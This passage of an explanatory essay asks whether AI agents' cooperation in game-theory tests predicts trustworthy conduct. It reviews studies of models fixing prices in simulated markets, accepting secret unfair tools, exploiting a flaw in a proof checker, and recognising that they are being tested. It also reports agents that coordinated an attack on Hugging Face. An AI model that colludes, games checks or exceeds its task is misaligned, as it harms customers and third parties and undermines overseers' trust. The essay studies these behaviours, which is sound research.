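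Cooperating with a similar partner can be self-interested. Suppose an agent reads a score of 80% as an 80% chance that its partner will make the same choice, and expects the partner to defect otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating then earns 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points on average, while defecting earns 1. This reasoning is controversial because the agent's choice doesn't cause its partner's choice, and defecting earns one point more whatever the partner does. But the models that cooperated often reasoned this way, and they seldom mentioned the welfare of both players.

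The argument works only if the score is evidence of how the partner will choose. Kundu and colleagues therefore varied what they told the models about the score's source, from moral dilemmas to coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more as the score rose, even when told it came from coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored the random scores but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Gemini 3 Flash also cooperated in some games after reading only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

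A dishonest partner could exploit this by claiming to be similar. The effect could also mislead a tester who tells copies of one model that they are playing each other. The copies may cooperate because each expects the other to make the same choice, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how they would treat anyone else. This is another possible explanation for Gemini's fair play with its own copies in So Long Sucker, if they recognised one another. The effect was much weaker in games with more than two players, so it may do little to prevent free-riding in a group.

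### Testing how an agent treats strangers

Steady cooperation with one known partner doesn't show how an agent treats strangers, because the known partner can retaliate. A tester could check this by giving the agent a single decision with a stranger, in two versions. In the first, the stranger can tell the agent's future partners what the agent chose. In the second, nobody else will find out. An agent that helps only in the first version is probably protecting its reputation.

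As with the earlier tests, the tester should run both versions with and without an instruction to maximise points. The tester should also vary how the prompt describes the stranger. If the agent helps strangers only when the prompt calls them teammates or says they are similar to it, it may treat other people's agents much worse than copies of itself.

Groups need a different test, because an agent that stops contributing may be punishing a free-rider or becoming one. The tester could let the agent fine the free-rider at little cost and without affecting anyone else. In the three-player game above, if B fines C and goes on contributing, B is enforcing cooperation without hurting A. If B doesn't use the fine and keeps its 20 tokens, C's free-riding looks more like an excuse.

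## Whether cooperation in a game means trustworthy conduct outside it

An agent can cooperate with every partner and still harm people who aren't playing. The scores in these games include only what the players earn, so they don't measure that harm. A good record may also depend on conditions that change once the agent leaves the game, such as its instructions and the scenario in which the choice is presented.

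### Two sellers and their customers

Suppose two shops, A and B, sell the same umbrella, which costs each shop $4. Each shop can charge $10 or $8. A hundred customers come every day, and each buys one umbrella from the cheaper shop. If the prices match, the shops split the customers equally. The table shows their daily profits in dollars, with A's first.

| | B charges $10 | B charges $8 |
|---|---|---|
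| **A charges $10** | 300, 300 | 0, 400 |
| **A charges $8** | 400, 0 | 200, 200 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging $10 counts as cooperating, so on a single day two self-interested shops both charge $8.

Suppose that after each day the two shops compete again the next day with probability δ, and that each will charge $8 permanently if the other ever undercuts it. Undercutting earns a shop an extra $100 that day but loses it $100 on every later day, so the shops can keep the price at $10 if δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.8, a shop expects to earn $1,500 in total by keeping its price high and $1,200 by undercutting immediately.

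Economists call this collusion, and competition law generally forbids such agreements. Collusion depends on the same memory and threat of retaliation that keep two grim-trigger players cooperating. Together the shops earn $200 a day more than they would at $8, all of it paid by their customers. In practice, some people would also go without an umbrella. A researcher who looked only at the shops' profits would record full cooperation and count a shop that cut its price as the defector.

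The arrangements that raised cooperation in *CoopEval* could also help a cartel. Suppose the shops sign a contract under which, if only one of them undercuts, it pays the other $250. Charging $10 is then better for each shop whatever the other does. No court would enforce that contract, but a marketplace that let agents write and enforce their own contracts might do so by accident, which would make the agents cooperate more reliably but compete less.

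Whether such an agent is trustworthy also depends on who is judging it. It keeps its word to the other shop and makes money for its owner, who may be happy with it at first but change their mind if a regulator investigates.

### Models that fixed prices

Language models have formed cartels in simulated markets without anyone telling them to. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a forum post from 2025, six language models traded over eight rounds, three as buyers and three as sellers. They submitted sealed bids and asking prices, and the price of each trade was halfway between the two. The agents could message one another. They were instructed to maximise profit over the whole session, with no mention of coordinating.

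Sellers used the messages to agree on minimum prices. They also arranged to take turns, as when Grok 4 wrote, "Let's rotate who gets the high bid". OpenAI's o3 then read the records and rated each game's illegality out of 10. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 to 75% for Grok 4, with DeepSeek R1 at 71%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 39%, Claude Opus 4 at 36% and GPT-4o at 23%.

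The rotation that copies of Gemini proposed in So Long Sucker looked like a sign of fairness. The sellers' rotation was similarly fair to the sellers, but it came at the buyers' expense.

The percentages are rough because they rest on a language model's ratings, not legal judgments, and that model, o3, was also one of the traders, with a score of 51%. Some of the exchanges o3 flagged were between a seller and a buyer, who in most markets may agree on any price. In one game where sellers couldn't message each other, Claude Opus 4 agreed with a buyer that it would ask 40 and the buyer would bid 64, giving a price of 52. This presumably helped the two trade ahead of their rivals, but it isn't a cartel in the usual sense.

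The prompt may also have encouraged collusion. It described each agent's only role as executing trades and said another system handled risk checks, so an agent could conclude that it wasn't responsible for legality. The post suggests a future test that adds an explicit ban on coordinating prices. The models in this test had a profit target and a way to talk but no such ban, so the results don't show whether they would have broken one.

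Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) varied the conditions more systematically in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. They define collusion as secretive cooperation that harms another party. Sellers colluded more when they could communicate directly, and some models were more prone to it than others. Oversight and urgent messages from authority figures also affected how much they colluded. Such collusion therefore depends partly on the market's design, which its operator can change.

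### Tools that the other players don't know about

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents an optional advantage in two four-player games. They told the agents that coordinating would be unfair, which nobody had done in the auctions. In Liar's Bar, which is purely competitive, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. The next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge runs a higher risk of elimination. In Cleanup, players compete for apples but all depend on somebody keeping a shared river clean, because the apples don't grow otherwise. Players can also freeze a neighbour for a few turns.

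The advantage was either a secret channel for messages or a secret hint about strategy. The standard offer described the advantage as secret and unfair to the others, and an agent could refuse it without penalty. An agent that accepted chose a partner, who also had to agree.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. The wording of the offer mattered a great deal. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the channel and the second is for the hint.

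| Share of offers accepted | Offer says the tool is unfair | Neutral wording | Offer raises ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 100%, 98% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 16% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 3%, 0% |
| **Mistral-7B** | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 81%, 83% |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 0%, 0% | 58%, 90% | 0%, 0% |
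| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0%, 0% | 100%, 49% | 0%, 0% |

The two models that refused the tools often accepted them when the offer didn't call them unfair, and four newer models also accepted them under this neutral wording. The two models took ordinary tools with neutral descriptions at most 37% of the time, so they weren't simply agreeing to everything. As Zeng and Rudzicz point out, someone who wants an agent to collude has no reason to warn it that collusion is unfair.

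Each of the many figures of exactly 0% or 100% comes from making nearly the same offer again and again, so these figures don't show that the models have firm principles. A hundred repetitions measure a model's reaction to one wording very precisely, but the model may give the opposite answer to a paraphrase. Most models accepted as often without being ordered to win, so the order wasn't the main cause. GPT-4.1 was an exception and took the hint only 14% of the time without the order.

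A model's willingness to form an alliance also didn't determine whether one formed. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the hint, but only 3% of its acceptances led to an alliance, because it nearly always picked Claude as its partner and Claude declined. In a group without Claude, the results could have been quite different.

To see what the tools did once active, Zeng and Rudzicz had four small models play full games. In Liar's Bar, agents challenged other players 98% of the time before they got the secret channel and 31% of the time afterwards. Their scores tripled. About three quarters of their messages contained a pact not to challenge each other. The two partners reciprocated extremely well, and they would have seemed very trustworthy to an experimenter who recorded only how they treated each other. The hint is weaker evidence because it was an explicit instruction to spare the partner.

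In Cleanup, the players outside the alliance almost stopped cleaning the river and freezing others, and rewards became much less equal.

Liar's Bar is a game about lying, and the standard offer of the channel came from the game's designer, so an agent might reasonably treat the channel as part of the rules. This probably explains some of the acceptances, since GPT-4.1 accepted only 52% of the time when the offer no longer mentioned the designer. Most models still accepted that version of the offer.

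### Agents that gave up their own success

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on a very large number of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two people from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examine the records, and their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and much of the group's work went into finding a way to pass without solving them.

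Some agents helped others by running what METR calls self-risking experiments. For example, an agent might try to shut down the program it was supposed to work on to see what would happen. The others learned from the result, but the agent would almost certainly fail its own task unless the experiment succeeded.

Making sacrifices for partners can show that an agent is loyal to its group, but it gives people outside the group little reason to trust the agent. In a game, an agent that gave up its own score for its partners just before its run ended would look very trustworthy. In this case, though, the partners were other agents engaged in an attack, and OpenAI and Hugging Face were harmed.

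The agents may also have given up less than it seems. Some were recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their budget left, and some believed their score was already lost. One recruiter used this as an argument, saying the experiment would save hundreds of others, and apparently asked an agent to honour its commitment. Keeping that commitment would have meant helping the group cheat.

According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack lay outside their tasks and was unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board soon took part. The investigators inferred these motives from the agents' written reasoning, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

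Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists this as one of several cases in which the safety of single agents did not carry over to groups. That is a problem for any test that pairs one agent with one scripted partner, however carefully the tester chooses the partner's moves.

### Cheats and whistleblowers from the same model

An experiment at Google DeepMind had a more mixed result. Clark (2026) describes it in detail in the AI newsletter *Import AI 472*. A hundred agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to prove 71 mathematical statements. They could post on a public board, write to each other privately and read a shared library of accepted proofs. They were told to produce genuine proofs and warned that cheating would earn no credit.

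After the group had solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic checker that let it get credit without a real proof. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents used this flaw to get credit for the remaining 34 problems. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) explains that the method first spread through the library, to which the system automatically added every accepted submission. Agents later also shared it in messages.

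Nine agents cheated readily, and five more joined in after hesitating. Twenty-four refused and protested by warning others, complaining to the organisers and suggesting repairs. One of them announced that it would stop proving anything until the organisers restored integrity. The other 62 never noticed, because the problems ran out while they were still working.

Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that 14% of agents cheated. That figure includes agents that never knew about the flaw and so couldn't exploit it. Of the 38 that knew, 14 (37%) cheated and 24 (63%) refused. Some agents both used the flaw and reported it.

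All hundred agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro under the same prohibition, but some cheated and others reported cheating, so neither behavior characterizes the model as a whole. What each agent saw seems to have affected what it did. Some agents saw fake proofs in the library and concluded that the threat of losing credit was a bluff. Solved problems also disappeared from the common pool, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and then find that a cheat had already taken the credit. Several agents gave up honest work after this happened to them repeatedly. These are the agents' own explanations from a single run, and the agents might divide differently in another.

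The run also shows why helping one's peers is a poor measure of trustworthiness by itself. Agents that shared the trick were helping their peers, but the whistleblowers who demanded that those peers be disqualified were the ones keeping faith with the people who had set the task. The whistleblowers achieved little, partly because nobody read their complaints at the time. The complaint channel "operated unmonitored during the run", according to a passage from the paper that skybrian quotes on a discussion site in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*. The agents also had no way to remove a false proof or penalise a cheat.

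### Instructions, characters and stories

A company that deploys an agent usually gives it a role and instructions, and these can change how it treats others. In an early experiment, Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of altruistic and selfish attitudes and had it play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The model's play matched the descriptions to some extent, but it was worse at reciprocating what its partner had done.

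GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and newer ones are probably much better at playing a role, which makes the tester's problem worse. Someone can choose an agent for its excellent record in cooperation games and then instruct it to negotiate ruthlessly. The record describes the model with the prompt it had during the games, so a tester should use the prompt the agent will have at work.

The story around a game matters too. MoralSim, a set of experiments from 2025, presented the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game as situations in which the choice with the highest payoff was unethical, such as breaking a contract or violating users' privacy. The models didn't consistently choose the ethical option, and more capable models were not generally more ethical. Their choices depended strongly on which game the story was based on and on whether the agent's survival was at stake.

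*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a larger scale, with 1,535 stories about risks from AI. Each describes a single decision with the structure of a known two-player game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. Across 15 models, 39% of choices were not the best for the two sides together.

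The table gives the share of choices that were best for both sides in two of the games. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means cooperating. In a stag hunt, each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates too, so the only reason not to cooperate is fear that the other won't.

| Share of choices best for both sides | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 98% | 70% |
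| **GPT-4o** | 79% | 72% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 75% | 72% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 59% | 31% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18% | 85% |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 8% | 26% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2% | 20% |
| **Average of all 15 models** | 47% | 57% |

Four of these models also played *CoopEval*'s single-round prisoner's dilemma, where the recent ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, almost always defected. In the stories, those two cooperated 75% and 59% of the time, respectively. Their behavior in one study is therefore a poor guide to their behavior in the other.

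Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. *CoopEval* told its players to maximise points and gave the moves meaningless labels, while the stories involve wars and medical errors. In the weapons story, the minister speaks in the first person and the model picks an option for him, so the model is closer to an adviser than a player. A model might more readily advise someone to keep an arms limit than give up its own points. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

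The stories look more like real decisions than a table of points does, but they still give the model more information than an agent at work usually has. The weapons story sets out all four possible outcomes and how good each would be for both sides. An agent at work rarely gets such a summary, and may not notice that anyone else's interests are involved. The test also used stories that GPT-5.1, one of the 15 models tested, had written and selected.

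*GT-HarmBench* shares a limitation with simpler games. It scores an outcome by adding up the two sides' payoffs, so if the two umbrella shops appeared in it, charging $10 would count as the best result.

### Recognising the game, or the test

A model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma may defect, which is the textbook answer, or it may cooperate, because so many writers conclude from the game that people should. In both cases, a tester would learn what the model has read about the game rather than how it behaves outside it.

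*CoopEval* tried to prevent this by using neutral labels, but a capable model can still identify the game from its payoffs, which the labels don't change. Presenting the game as a story may not hide it either. Two people sorted 30 of *GT-HarmBench*'s stories by the underlying game, without seeing the payoffs as numbers, and agreed on 26. This suggests that people can recognize the game from the story, and a language model probably can too.

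A tester could check whether a model is just recognizing the prisoner's dilemma by keeping the famous story and changing the payoffs. For example, each prisoner could be offered a shorter sentence for staying silent, whatever the other does. A model that still confesses is probably repeating an answer it has learned. *GT-HarmBench* includes a somewhat similar test, with 28 stories in which the best choice for each side is also best for both. Every model made that choice at least 96% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast, which defected in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas, made it every time. The models were therefore responding to the situation rather than defecting by habit. But these stories were new, so they don't show what a model does when a familiar story has different payoffs.

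An agent could also behave differently if it knows it is being tested. Cobben and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 read the reasoning of ten models for signs that they had recognised the test and adapted to pass it. It found such signs in 0.34% of cases on average, and in no more than 2% for any model. These low rates are only partly reassuring, because the check can only detect suspicions that a model writes down.

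Clark recounts that at least one agent in the DeepMind run wrote down its guess that the whole simulation was an evaluation of AI safety. The same agent demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats. It may have objected on principle or because it thought examiners were watching, and its behaviour fits both explanations.

An agent that believes it is being tested may behave better than usual to make a good impression. If it thinks it is only playing a game, it may behave worse than usual, because nobody gets hurt when it takes someone's points. People who would never cheat a colleague will still try to bankrupt one at Monopoly. So even if a tester knew that a model had recognised the game, the tester wouldn't know whether to expect better or worse conduct outside it.

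### Predicting conduct in ordinary work

The most direct way to find out whether cooperation in games predicts trustworthy conduct elsewhere is to measure both in the same models. Most of the experiments described so far measured only one. A tester could, for example, record how often each model cooperates in an announced last round, then give it bookkeeping work in which it comes across a mistake of its own that nobody else would notice. If the models that cooperate more often in last rounds also tend to report their mistakes, the game has some predictive value.

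Such a study may find little connection, because results that don't carry over from one game to another are unlikely to carry over to bookkeeping. In *GT-HarmBench*, GPT-5.2 was far more cooperative than Gemini 3 Flash in prisoner's dilemmas but far less cooperative in stag hunts, even though both games were one-decision stories in the same format. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, a single model's honesty also varied enormously between games.

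The number of models is also a problem. *GT-HarmBench* tested fifteen models from seven developers, and five of the models are OpenAI's. Models from one company often share training methods and data, so fifteen models provide much less independent evidence than fifteen people would. Differences in ability could also produce a misleading correlation. A model that loses track of the rounds may also fail to notice its bookkeeping mistakes, so it would score low on both measures for reasons unrelated to trustworthiness.

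A tester interested in one particular job may do better to build a game that resembles it. For an agent that will buy supplies, this could be a simulated market with the same instructions and message channels as the real job, and some customers who stand to lose. The results would be less general, since a tester could infer little from them about an agent that reviews medical records.

### What a game can hold fixed

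Games predict ordinary conduct uncertainly, but studying real incidents is also difficult because each happens once, with many causes at the same time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks and a shared message board, and some were under pressure from recruiters. The investigators couldn't remove one of these causes and run the week again. METR couldn't question the main model involved, and the agreed scope didn't include whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

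i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) reports three possible explanations for the self-sacrifice from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. Training may have made the agents so agreeable that they gave in to repeated requests. They may have absorbed ideas of solidarity from human writing, or their training may have rewarded results for a group. Rubin presents these as hypotheses, and the incident can't show which is correct.

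A game could at least narrow down the explanations. An experimenter could let an agent give up its own points to help a group, and vary whether another agent urges it to do so and whether its points are already lost. If the agent mostly gives up points when urged, agreeableness is a likely explanation. If it often does so unasked, while it still has points to lose, the other two explanations become more plausible. Separating those two would be harder, because it would probably require models with different training.

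Zeng and Rudzicz defend games on similar grounds, since an experimenter knows the incentives and can watch what follows from a choice. Using a game let them offer an agent the same tool twice and change only the description, which showed that Claude's refusal depended on the wording. A company that saw its agent turn down one dishonest offer at work would have had no reason to suspect that the wording mattered.

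The same method could show whether an agent cares about people outside the game. Two agents would run the umbrella shops for many days, with the profits in the table above. In one version, their instructions would say that customers pay the higher price themselves. In the other, a manufacturer that wants the umbrellas to seem exclusive would pay the shops the extra $2, so customers would pay $8 whichever price the shops chose. The shops' incentives would be identical in both versions. If the agents kept the price at $10 equally often in both, the cost to customers would not have affected their choice.
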